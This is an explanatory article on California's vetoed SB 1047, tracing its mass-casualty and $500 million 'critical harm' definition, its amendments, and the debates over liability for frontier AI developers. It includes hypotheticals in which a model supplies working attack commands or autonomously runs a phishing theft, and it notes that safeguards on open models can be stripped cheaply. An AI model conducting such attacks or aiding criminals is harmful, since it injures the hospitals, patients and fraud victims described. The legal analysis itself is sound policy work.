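# Mass-casualty and $500 million harm thresholds in frontier AI liability law

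## What SB 1047 counted as critical harm, and how the definition changed in 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, according to Tech Policy Press' tracker entry, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill applied only to "covered models," meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model (one given further training) also counted if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

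SB 1047's duties depended on the definition of "critical harm", which roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused in one of a few specified ways. Legislators in other states and in Congress have since written similar thresholds into bills with very different effects, from disclosure duties to immunity from suit. There is still dispute over which legal consequence, if any, should follow from such a threshold, and the answer depends a good deal on how the original bill used it.

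### Some legal background

Most American law on accidental harm is based on negligence. A person who injures someone by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a prudent person would take in the circumstances, has to pay for the injury. California has this rule in its Civil Code, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill for an April 2 hearing, lists it as the existing law on which SB 1047 would build.

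SB 1047 used a reasonable care standard rather than strict liability. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable regardless of how careful it was. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite, for example, generally pays for a neighbor's cracked wall even if the blasting was cautious. If a disaster happened despite an AI developer's good precautions, the developer would owe the full loss under strict liability but nothing under negligence.

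Courts can also award damages to compensate the injured party, and can add punitive damages if the conduct was bad enough. A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a statute, regardless of what anyone lost. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a court can issue one before any harm occurs. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

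### The final definition

Section 22602 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the final definition of critical harm, in the text that the Assembly passed on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. A harm counted only if it fit one of four descriptions and a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had "caused or materially enabled" it.

The weapons part of the definition covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. Financial damage did not count under this part, so if a radiological device had closed a port for a year and cost billions but hurt hardly anyone, the Attorney General would have had to rely on another part of the definition.

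Critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model had to conduct the attack itself or provide "precise instructions" for conducting it. Critical infrastructure meant physical or virtual assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in California.

Another part of the definition applied the same thresholds, mass casualties or $500 million in damage, to harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. The model's conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and it had to be conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Only crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence qualified, along with soliciting, aiding or abetting them.

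Last came the comparable-severity clause, which took in "other grave harms to public safety and security" as severe as those in the other limbs.

Section 22602 of SB 1047 defines fifteen terms but not "mass casualties" or "damage", so a court would have had to decide whether a dozen deaths were enough, and whether a hospital's lost revenue counted toward the $500 million threshold in the same way as its ruined servers. From January 1, 2026, that threshold would have changed every year with California's consumer price index.

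Three exclusions narrowed all of this:

- Harm from information that a model outputs did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information from sources other than a covered model.
- Harm from a covered model combined with other software did not count if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to do the harm.
- Harm did not count unless the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it.

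### How the wording got there

The bill originally used the term "hazardous capability", and lawmakers rewrote the definition several times between March and August. The June 5 print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the last version based on that term. The table compares it with the other versions.

| Text | Link between model and harm | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | The model's own conduct |
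|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | The model can be used to enable a harm that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model | At least $500 million of damage | At least $500 million of damage by autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human |
| June 5 | The same | At least $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | The same sum; the imagined human must have the necessary mental state, and the conduct must cause bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property |
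| June 18, committee amendments | Harm "caused or enabled" by the model | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Mass casualties or at least $500 million, by conduct amounting to a serious or violent felony |
| August 28–29, final | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model | The same measures; the model conducts the attack or gives "precise instructions" | The same measures; limited human oversight; crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |

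In the spring versions, deaths alone did not satisfy the cyberattack or autonomous-conduct limbs of the definition. An attack on a water system that killed hundreds of people but did modest property damage would have counted only under the catch-all. The June amendments closed that gap. The text included inflation indexing by June 5.

The larger change in June concerned the link between model and harm. In the analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the bill switched between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", and defined the second only by reference to the first. They proposed using "critical harm" throughout. They also objected to the test of whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. Their example was a robot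 that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered the robot, because its maker could have done the same harm just as easily with a knife.

According to the bill's author and sponsors, the test had a narrower purpose, which was to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced it with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript. Committee staff called their solution imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced model. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a covered model.

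Wiener amended the bill again on August 15, partly in response to the AI company Anthropic (Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). One change limited the bill to harms that the developer had caused or "materially enabled". Another narrowed the exclusion for public information to material that an ordinary person could reach. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers, as an expert might, for someone releasing a bioweapon. That model would still be enabling a critical harm, even though every paper was public. A third change replaced the developer's general duty to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk with a duty to take reasonable care.

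The phrase "materially enabled" restored some of what the committee had removed in June. Calvin explained that if a malicious actor modified a safe model into a dangerous one, but could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, the original developer had not materially enabled the harm. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, describes much the same test for judges, which is whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", without which the harm would not have happened. This again compares what happened with what would have happened without the model. The stabbing robot is covered this time, because a model that does the harm itself has caused it, so the question of enabling doesn't arise.

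The June 18 text lacks the "precise instructions" wording, but the guide to the August text includes it, so it was added sometime between the two. The wording removed general help with hacking from the cyberattack part of the definition.

### Where the threshold operated

Nearly every part of section 22603, which set out developers' duties, referred to critical harm. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol designed to meet its duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased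 the risk of a critical harm.

These duties concern future risk, so a developer could breach any of them without anyone coming to harm. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, correctly treats the $500 million figure as part of the description of what the safety plan has to guard against.

Section 22606, which set the penalties, did not use the $500 million threshold. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for a violation that caused even one death, bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or theft of property. A violation that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety also qualified, even if no harm had occurred. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for any later violation. For the cheapest model covered under the bill's $100 million test, those maximums would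 be about $10 million and $30 million.

Under SB 1047, a developer could have been penalized for harm far below $500 million if it resulted from a breach of the developer's duties, but would have faced no penalty for harm far above that threshold if it had taken reasonable care and met its other duties. The common summary, that developers became liable once their models did $500 million of damage, is therefore wrong. In judging care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were relevant but not conclusive.

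An August amendment added the limit on penalties, which Calvin presented as an answer to fears of premature enforcement. The limit did not apply to injunctions, which still required threatened irreparable injury under the general California standard. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages. The bill left other law in force, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim without meeting any threshold.

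### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose a criminal gang uses a covered model, trained with $200 million of computing power, to break into the systems of a large chain of California hospitals. The model supplies working commands for the chain's particular software, the gang runs them, and the hospitals turn patients away for three weeks. Nobody dies, but the damage comes to $600 million.

The target comes first. Losing a large hospital chain would have a debilitating effect on public health in the state, so its network is very likely critical infrastructure; a single dental practice would not be. The model did not carry out the attack, but commands written for this software are about as precise as instructions get. An essay on how ransomware works would have fallen short. The damage is above $500 million, provided that a court counts the lost revenue. (It would not stay above the line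 forever. With inflation at 3 percent a year, the seventh annual adjustment, in 2032, would have lifted the threshold to about $615 million.)

The next question is whether the model materially enabled the attack. It did if the gang lacked the skill to write the commands and had no one else to write them. If the gang's members were experienced intruders and the model only saved them an afternoon's work, the developer has a good defense. In the first case, the attack is a critical harm unless an exclusion applies.

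The developer is liable under the bill only if the Attorney General shows a violation. If the developer tested the model for exactly this ability, installed safeguards as good as its competitors', and lost to a trick no one had seen before, it may well have taken reasonable care, in which case there is no penalty. If it skipped tests that its own protocol called for and that would have exposed the problem, the violation has caused harm to property, and the penalty can reach $20 million for a first violation or $60 million for a later one. Even $60 million is only a tenth of the loss, so any real compensation would have to come through damages.

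If the damage is $400 million instead, the attack no longer meets the cyberattack part of the definition, and the comparable-severity clause is a weak basis for including a listed kind of harm that falls below the listed amount. The developer's position hardly changes, though, because its duty concerned the risk that the model posed at release, and a model that helped do $400 million of damage to one hospital chain could plausibly have done $500 million to another. If the developer was careless about that risk, the violation has still caused harm to property, and the maximum penalty is still $20 million. The smaller loss reduces the damages and gives the defense a somewhat better argument that the model was never capable of a critical harm.

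A phishing campaign that tricked a million people out of $600 each would cause $600 million in losses, but the cyberattack limb would not apply because private bank accounts are not critical infrastructure in any ordinary reading. If the model picked the victims, wrote to them and moved the money with little supervision, the limb for unsupervised conduct would apply, since the same conduct by a human would be theft. If a gang ran everything and used the model to polish its emails, that limb would be hard to apply, though the Attorney General might rely on the words about aiding and abetting. The trade association CCIA (2024) complained in a coalition letter of August 23 that the definition still covered automated phishing campaigns. That was true of some imaginable campaigns, but only enormous ones.

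If the same commands had already been on a public website, where an ordinary person could find and follow them, the exclusion would apply and the $600 million attack on the hospitals would not be a critical harm. This change helps the developer more than cutting the damage to $400 million did, because it alters the risk as well as the outcome. A model that can only repeat what anyone can look up does not pose the kind of risk that the duties addressed, so the developer may not have violated them. The exclusion covers only information, so the attack would still have counted if the model itself had used the public commands to break into the network.

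## The 2024 dispute over whether the threshold was too vague or too broad

SB 1047 kept changing while critics attacked it during most of 2024, so whether an objection to its threshold was right often depends on the month it was made. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill from the week it appeared, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and defended it, argued over the definition at particular length. They disagreed deeply about how much danger AI poses to humanity, and Ball acknowledged that this affected their other disagreements, but much of their argument was about how to read a statute.

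### Misuse of a general-purpose tool

Ball's main objection in February was that nobody can guarantee how people will use a general-purpose tool. Under the bill as introduced, a developer could avoid the heavier duties only by determining, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, Ball gave the example of an attack on a wastewater plant. A hacker with poor English tells a model that he is the plant's IT director and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email, and the hacker adds a malicious link and fakes the director's address. Ball had GPT-4 write such an email, and nothing in the request showed what it was for. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the plant's security, which the developer knows nothing about. He added that Apple could not guarantee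 that nobody would do serious harm with a MacBook it had not yet built.

Ball returned to the example in an email published on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*. He wrote that the difficulty was the word "used", because it is hard to say whether someone who gets one email from a model has used the model to attack the plant.

Mowshowitz replied in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that this was a "maximalist anti-realist reading". He said that nobody was proposing a standard under which a product could never do harm, and that if officials enforced every law to the letter, everyone would be in jail within the week. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball answered that he was reading the text as officials could enforce it, and that he knew of no other practical way to analyze a bill, especially one on a subject with little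 case law. He argued that federal agencies had spent two decades interpreting old statutes as broadly as they could, and asked who would decide when to enforce the law if enforcement was selective. He acknowledged that courts narrow bad laws, but said the litigation can bankrupt a young company.

That is a fair way to read a bill, but it has to account for the limiting words too. Even the February text had the "significantly more difficult" test, and Ball's hacker could have gotten the same email from a smaller model or a fluent friend. The example does show how demanding the standard of proof was. The developer had to rule out a hazardous capability with a margin for safety, and if it wanted the exemption from the start, it had to do so before training the model.

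The August amendments dealt with most of this. According to Mowshowitz, the new text made a developer responsible only if its model had materially enabled the harm and the developer's lack of reasonable care had led to it. The phishing email meets neither condition, since the hacker had other ways to get it and a developer is hardly careless because its model writes a routine notice about passwords.

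In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball focused on the phrase "precise instructions". He argued that, depending on how a court read the phrase, users could trick nearly any current model into giving precise instructions for a cyberattack. He still called the standards murky, and he feared they would amount to strict liability in practice, since a good safety plan was only one of the things a court would weigh. He conceded that if models really were becoming that dangerous, a bill like this one, particularly as amended, would be among the lightest ways of dealing with it, but he didn't think the evidence showed that they were.

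On a Lawfare podcast after the veto, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), Ball conceded a little more, praising the requirement to publish safety plans. He thought that comparing a developer's plan with those of its peers would have helped clarify what reasonable care meant. But he maintained that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant.

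The bill did not define "materially enabled," so it was fair to call the phrase vague. Mowshowitz wrote that the attacker must have had no alternative means, but that reading is stricter than the words require. A model that halved the cost of making a bioweapon probably would not have materially enabled the attack, because a determined group could have paid the full cost, but a model that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would have. Such vagueness is not unusual, and courts settle similar questions in ordinary negligence cases, but the first developer to be sued would have had to pay to litigate this one.

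### Small harms that add up

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, worried instead that a court could use the comparable-severity clause in the spring text to add up many small harms, such as medical errors or scam emails, until they totaled $500 million.

Mowshowitz thought the structure of the definition ruled this out. The clauses on cyberattacks and autonomous conduct both set conditions besides the $500 million of damage, and those conditions would be redundant if that sum alone were enough under the catch-all clause. He concluded that a harm outside the list had to be as acute as the listed ones or much larger, which for scattered medical errors meant billions of dollars. He still called the worry reasonable and suggested adding words to exclude harms that were merely the downside of beneficial use.

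One reader objected that the bill never defined "severity". A court could require $500 million in damage for the listed harms but decide which unlisted harms were equally severe, accepting a smaller sum if the kind of harm was worse. On this reading, the list would still serve a purpose, but the catch-all for unlisted harms would have no real limit.

Mowshowitz's reading is stronger. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and they avoid readings that make other words pointless. The clause also concerned threats to "public safety and security", a phrase that does not naturally describe a million small billing frauds. Mowshowitz recorded in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the drafters had put "grave" before "threats" by June, though they did not adopt his wording about beneficial use. The objection still has some force for intermediate harms,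 such as a large riot or a week without emergency phone lines. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on the Lawfare podcast that he was not sure what the comparable harms included. He also recalled that Wiener had insisted to him that the bill's language was not ambiguous.

Pope's concern fits the clause on autonomous conduct better than the catch-all. Unlike the original wording on cyberattacks, that clause never required a single incident or related ones, so a phishing campaign that a model ran with little supervision could have reached $500 million through the sum of separate losses. Most people would probably want a law on catastrophic AI harm to cover such a campaign.

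### Whether $500 million was the right figure

Some critics called the bill's numbers arbitrary. Mowshowitz partly agreed, saying they were guesses and round numbers, though careful ones. He compared them to speed limits, which have to draw a line somewhere even though nobody believes that 54 miles per hour is safe and 56 is not.

His explanation mostly concerned the figures that decided which models the bill covered, and the comparison suits those well. A developer that spent $99 million on computing power had no duties, while one that spent $101 million could have all of them. The exact figure mattered little for the $500 million threshold because, as in the hospital example, a model capable of slightly less damage can probably do slightly more. The order of magnitude still mattered a great deal. Ball said in February that people would be quite concerned about an AI that autonomously did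 $50 million of damage, which is a reason to think the threshold was too high.

Two past incidents caused estimated losses well above the $500 million threshold. NotPetya, malware that the Russian military released against Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, about 20 times the threshold, and former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed the figure to Wired. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance firm that tracks cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, more than 10 times the threshold. Mowshowitz cited the CrowdStrike outage to show that losses above $500 million do occur.

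Even if a covered model had played some part, neither event would necessarily have been a critical harm. NotPetya was at least a cyberattack, but the Attorney General would have had to tie it to infrastructure that mattered to California. The attackers were also skilled enough to succeed without help, so the developer of a model that only saved them time would have had the same defense as in the hospital example.

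If an AI agent with little supervision had written and sent the update that accidentally caused the CrowdStrike outage, the damage would have passed $500 million within hours. But a human who made that mistake would not normally have committed a crime, so the autonomous-conduct clause would not have applied without something like recklessness or gross negligence. The outage could then have qualified only under the comparable-severity clause, on the argument that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals were a grave harm to public safety. A loss ten times the threshold could easily have fallen outside the definition, because the definition was limited more by the kind of event than by the dollar figure.

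### Responsibility for users and for other people's fine-tunes

Technology investors and trade groups objected to holding developers responsible for what users do. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported on a letter in which Y Combinator, which funds startups, argued that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who abuse the models. The industry group Chamber of Progress attacked the early requirement to certify a model's safety in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It complained that developers would have to foresee harm by any user of any app built on their model, and would risk a perjury charge if they failed. The same page quotes a newspaper column in which Ball compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

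The fear of perjury was exaggerated even before the August amendments removed the perjury provision. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that a perjury conviction in California requires a statement that the speaker knew was false. It also quotes Wiener's reply to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that harms resulting from a model are not perjury.

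The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (August 2024) argues more broadly that the bill tried to prevent "any kind of foreseeable harm", including harm that did not come directly from the model. The letter is wrong about "any kind" of harm, since the bill excluded foreseeable harms that fell outside its definition. It is right that the bill covered indirect harm, including harm by users, which supporters intended. The idea is not new, since a gun shop that sells to an obviously dangerous customer can be liable for what the customer does, but it departs from the broad liability waivers that software developers are used to.

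The objection was more serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Chamber of Progress, said that developers of these models would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". His claim was close to true of the spring text. Brookings confirms that the May 16 version let someone alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. In principle, a company could have released a harmless model and still been responsible for the result after a stranger spent far more on further training than the original had cost.

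Mowshowitz had asked for a fix, and the June text included one. It shifted responsibility to the new developer once further training used more than 25 percent of the original computing power. Under that rule, the original developer of a model that cost $1 billion to train would have stayed responsible until someone spent about $250 million on further training. The August text replaced the percentage with fixed thresholds of $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations.

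People usually called the new rule the $10 million line, but a fine-tune had to meet both the $10 million threshold and a computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million, so someone else could have spent $20 million fine-tuning a model and left the original developer responsible. As computing became cheaper, $10 million would have become the effective limit.

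Neither line helps much with the fine-tunes that people worried about most, because removing a model's safeguards is quick and cheap. Brookings puts it at 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the leading open models of the time. A developer that published its weights would therefore have had to consider what the model could do without its safeguards. If it could materially enable a critical harm, a court might well have found the release careless.

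One critic of the spring text, Nick Moran, compared this to a ban on selling blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in them. In his example, a stranger trains a model with no knowledge of chemical weapons on weapons manuals. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison depends on how much the trained model adds to the manuals. If a cheap fine-tune makes the weapon far easier to build, he argued, most of the dangerous ability came from the original developer's expensive work, whereas the maker of a blank book contributes almost nothing to what someone writes in it.

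By autumn the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Ball said on the podcast that he could not see how SB 1047 was compatible with open versions of the much more capable models he expected in three or four years. Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might stop some of those releases and thought it should, because a company that cannot take reasonable care against a catastrophe should not publish the weights. Ball had also complained that the bill ignored trade-offs between safety and performance. This complaint is less convincing because reasonable care already involves weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk, and a developer could have argued that the benefits of openness justified a small risk.

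No amendment resolved the open-weight objection, and better drafting would not have done so either. An open-weight developer cannot withdraw a released model or monitor how people use it, so any duty of care that covers misuse will burden open releases more heavily. Brookings adds that ordinary negligence law may already impose much the same duty, in which case the bill changed less than either side believed. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the August amendments as "window dressing", according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*.

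### What an ordinary person could find

The exclusion for public information produced a smaller dispute in August. Supporters often described the exclusion as broader than it was. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047*, a summary from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, states that harms from AI outputs did not count if the information was already publicly available. The amended text also required that an ordinary person be able to get the information.

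Some critics thought this made the exclusion very narrow. They argued that the "ordinary person" in negligence law knows that ice makes roads slippery but not much about computers or biology. A brilliant science teacher on YouTube is not liable when one viewer out of millions builds a weapon, but the developer of a model that explained the same textbooks equally well might be.

The exclusion depended on what information an ordinary person could access, which includes a great deal that he does not already know. He could also ask a smaller AI model, which the bill did not cover, to explain it. The exclusion would have grown as those models improved.

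The test depends on more than access, however, because Calvin's example of obscure virology papers only makes sense if expert synthesis counts as something more than the papers themselves. The exclusion probably covered a model that found a public document for a user, but probably not one that did a specialist's work on a hundred public documents. It is uncertain whether it covered a very clear explanation of public material. Losing the exclusion did not by itself make a developer liable.

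### The case that the definition was narrow

Wiener presented the bill as deliberately modest. In an open letter of May 20, Wiener (2024) said he had rejected automatic liability for damage, mandatory state licensing before release, and a right for any member of the public to sue under the bill. Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, made a similar case in August, calling the amended bill "light-touch" and pointing to its new requirement of material enablement.

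Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, thought the definition targeted the wrong harms. She wanted lawmakers to address demonstrable problems such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024). Wiener answered that other bills covered many of those problems. Lofgren's objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint that SB 1047 covered every foreseeable harm, and her description fits the bill's text better.

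Ball offered one more reason to doubt that the definition was narrow. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he observed that American policymakers use "critical infrastructure" for almost everything, including casinos and ballparks. He was discussing other kinds of AI regulation, though, and SB 1047 defined the term more tightly, with a test of debilitating effect that few ballparks would have met.

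Few events would ever have met the definition, as the sponsors said, but the bill would still have required substantial work from developers. To judge whether a model could cause one of those events, a developer would have had to test its skill in biology, chemistry and hacking, consider what other people could do with it after fine-tuning, and explain in writing why the remaining risk was acceptable. A higher dollar threshold would have removed hardly any of that work, since the tests for a $5 billion cyberattack are much the same as the tests for a $500 million one.

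## Whether liability should wait for a catastrophe: Anthropic, tort scholars and the veto

SB 1047 would have required developers to do this testing before any harm had occurred. Until an amendment in August 2024, the bill would also have let the state seek large penalties from a developer simply for doing it badly. Anthropic already tested its own models in a similar way, but it wanted the state to step in only after something went wrong. In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature rewrote it to focus on liability for actual catastrophes.

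### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic agreed that AI companies had too little incentive of their own to prevent catastrophes, but objected that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a new state agency with no experience building such models could easily require the wrong things.

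Under Anthropic's plan, any company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to publish a safety plan, but the company would decide what went into it and could disregard catastrophic risks if it thought them imaginary. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to write, publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

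Anthropic also answered the comparison with Ford and the bank robber. It accepted that a laptop maker should not be liable when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker cannot realistically prevent it. A developer, however, can train a model to refuse to help, and Anthropic argued that this ability creates a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

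In its letter, Anthropic kept mass casualties and $500 million as the definition of a catastrophe and asked only to remove the comparable-severity clause and exclude authorized military and intelligence operations. But under its plan, the clause about safety plans would have applied if the hospital attack did $600 million of damage and not if it did $400 million, whereas under SB 1047 the developer's position was much the same in both cases. Hospitals that lost $400 million could still have sued for ordinary negligence, and a court would probably have looked at the safety plan anyway, but lawyers would have had a much stronger reason to dispute whether the damage reached $500 million.

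### What Anthropic got in August

The August 15 amendments adopted much of this. As Calvin explained, they made the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care, dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, and removed the perjury provision, the uniform pricing rules, and model deletion as a named remedy.

Anthropic got a compromise on penalties. The new limit required harm or imminent risk, but not a catastrophe. The Government Operations Agency took over some of the abolished division's work and gained the power to write binding rules for auditors. The legislature kept the comparable-severity clause, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Anthropic wanted 15 days) and the duty of cloud providers to identify large customers.

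Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21 that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's own version. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still worried that the bill could bring back enforcement before harm in other ways, because auditors would have to measure compliance with a general duty of reasonable care and the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

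In the second letter, Anthropic expected that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed safety rules might start to make sense in as little as two or three. On that timetable, the first catastrophe could easily happen while the state was still waiting for best practices to settle, which is a problem for the position in the first letter.

### The objection that this is too late

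The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the amendments had severely weakened the bill, though he still wanted Newsom to sign it. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* (2024), he complained that the state could now basically use it only after something very bad had happened. He argued that lawsuits take years, and that companies worth billions might "roll the dice" and let their lawyers deal with the consequences.

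This overstates what the August text did, since injunctions and penalties for imminent risk survived. It better describes what Anthropic had asked for, although even that kept an exception for imminent catastrophe. The exception would have been hard to use, because the Attorney General would have had to learn of the danger and prove it in court before the harm occurred, with no say over what the developer tested for.

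Supporters of liability reply that it works mainly before anyone sues, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster will spend money to avoid one. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, told Marcus that AI developers already had a duty to take reasonable care, "just like everyone else", and that SB 1047 mostly clarified this. He saw considerable value in that, because a legal duty does not deter people who have never heard of it. In October 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, approved a project to set out principles of civil liability for AI. Courts often follow the institute's summaries of the law.

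Companies' voluntary safety standards may already matter in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found the owner negligent even though most tugs had no receiver, because one cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. A court could similarly find an AI company negligent for skipping an inexpensive test, even if every other company skipped it too.

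### Strict liability or negligence

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, thought the reasonable care standard was too weak. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), which discussed the spring version of the bill, argued that nobody knows how to make frontier models safe, so a developer can follow every known precaution and still cause a disaster. The Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation if no one had yet thought of a better precaution. Weil wanted developers to be liable regardless of fault, at least for harm arising from the unpredictability of these systems.

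American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and create a highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. Weil used SB 1047's $500 million figure to argue that frontier AI qualifies. If a developer builds a system that could plausibly do more than that much damage, and nobody knows how to make it safe, he found it hard to see how the risk could fail the test. The threshold would then help decide which activities deserve strict liability, although the bill's drafters did not use it that way.

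The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. Weil answered that a model worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable after its developer has paid for the harm. That works if the developer collects most of the benefit, but Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that developers often do not. Suppose a company publishes a model that is good at finding software flaws, and the model helps a few attackers and many defenders. Under strict liability, the company pays for the attacks but gets no credit for the attacks the model helped prevent. Under negligence, a court can consider both the harm and the benefit. Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers give most of the value away.

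Weil continued the argument in a July 2026 manuscript. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that courts in negligence cases consider only whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution, so negligence law cannot make a developer liable for deciding to build or release a dangerous model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The drug case may support him less than it seems to, because a frontier model is useful to millions of people and will rarely be "too harmful for anyone". But a jury told to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done is unlikely to care much whether the company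 was careless in how it released the model or in releasing it at all.

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey assign some AI harms to negligence and others to products liability or strict liability, and reject a single rule for all of them.

### Harm too large to pay for

Negligence and strict liability both become less effective when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

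Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $100 million, so society would want the developer to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But a developer worth $100 billion cannot pay more than that, so its expected liability is 1/10,000 of $100 billion, or $10 million. The remaining $90 million of expected loss falls on other people, and the developer has no financial reason to reduce it.

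In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his main law review article on the subject, Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller incidents that arise from the same danger. If the model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a related incident that the developer can afford to pay for, an extra $9 billion in damages for that incident adds $90 million to the developer's expected costs, which closes the gap.

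For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 capped the civil penalty for a first violation at $10 million, which was 1/900 of the sum required for this purpose. Weil complained that the bill gave courts no guidance on the size of punitive damages. He also objected to basing the civil penalty on training costs, since an expensive model is not necessarily dangerous.

The result depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If it is 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives $90 billion, which would nearly wipe out the company. If it is 1 in 100,000, the calculation gives $900 million. A jury would have to choose between these figures after hearing experts who disagree by more than a factor of ten.

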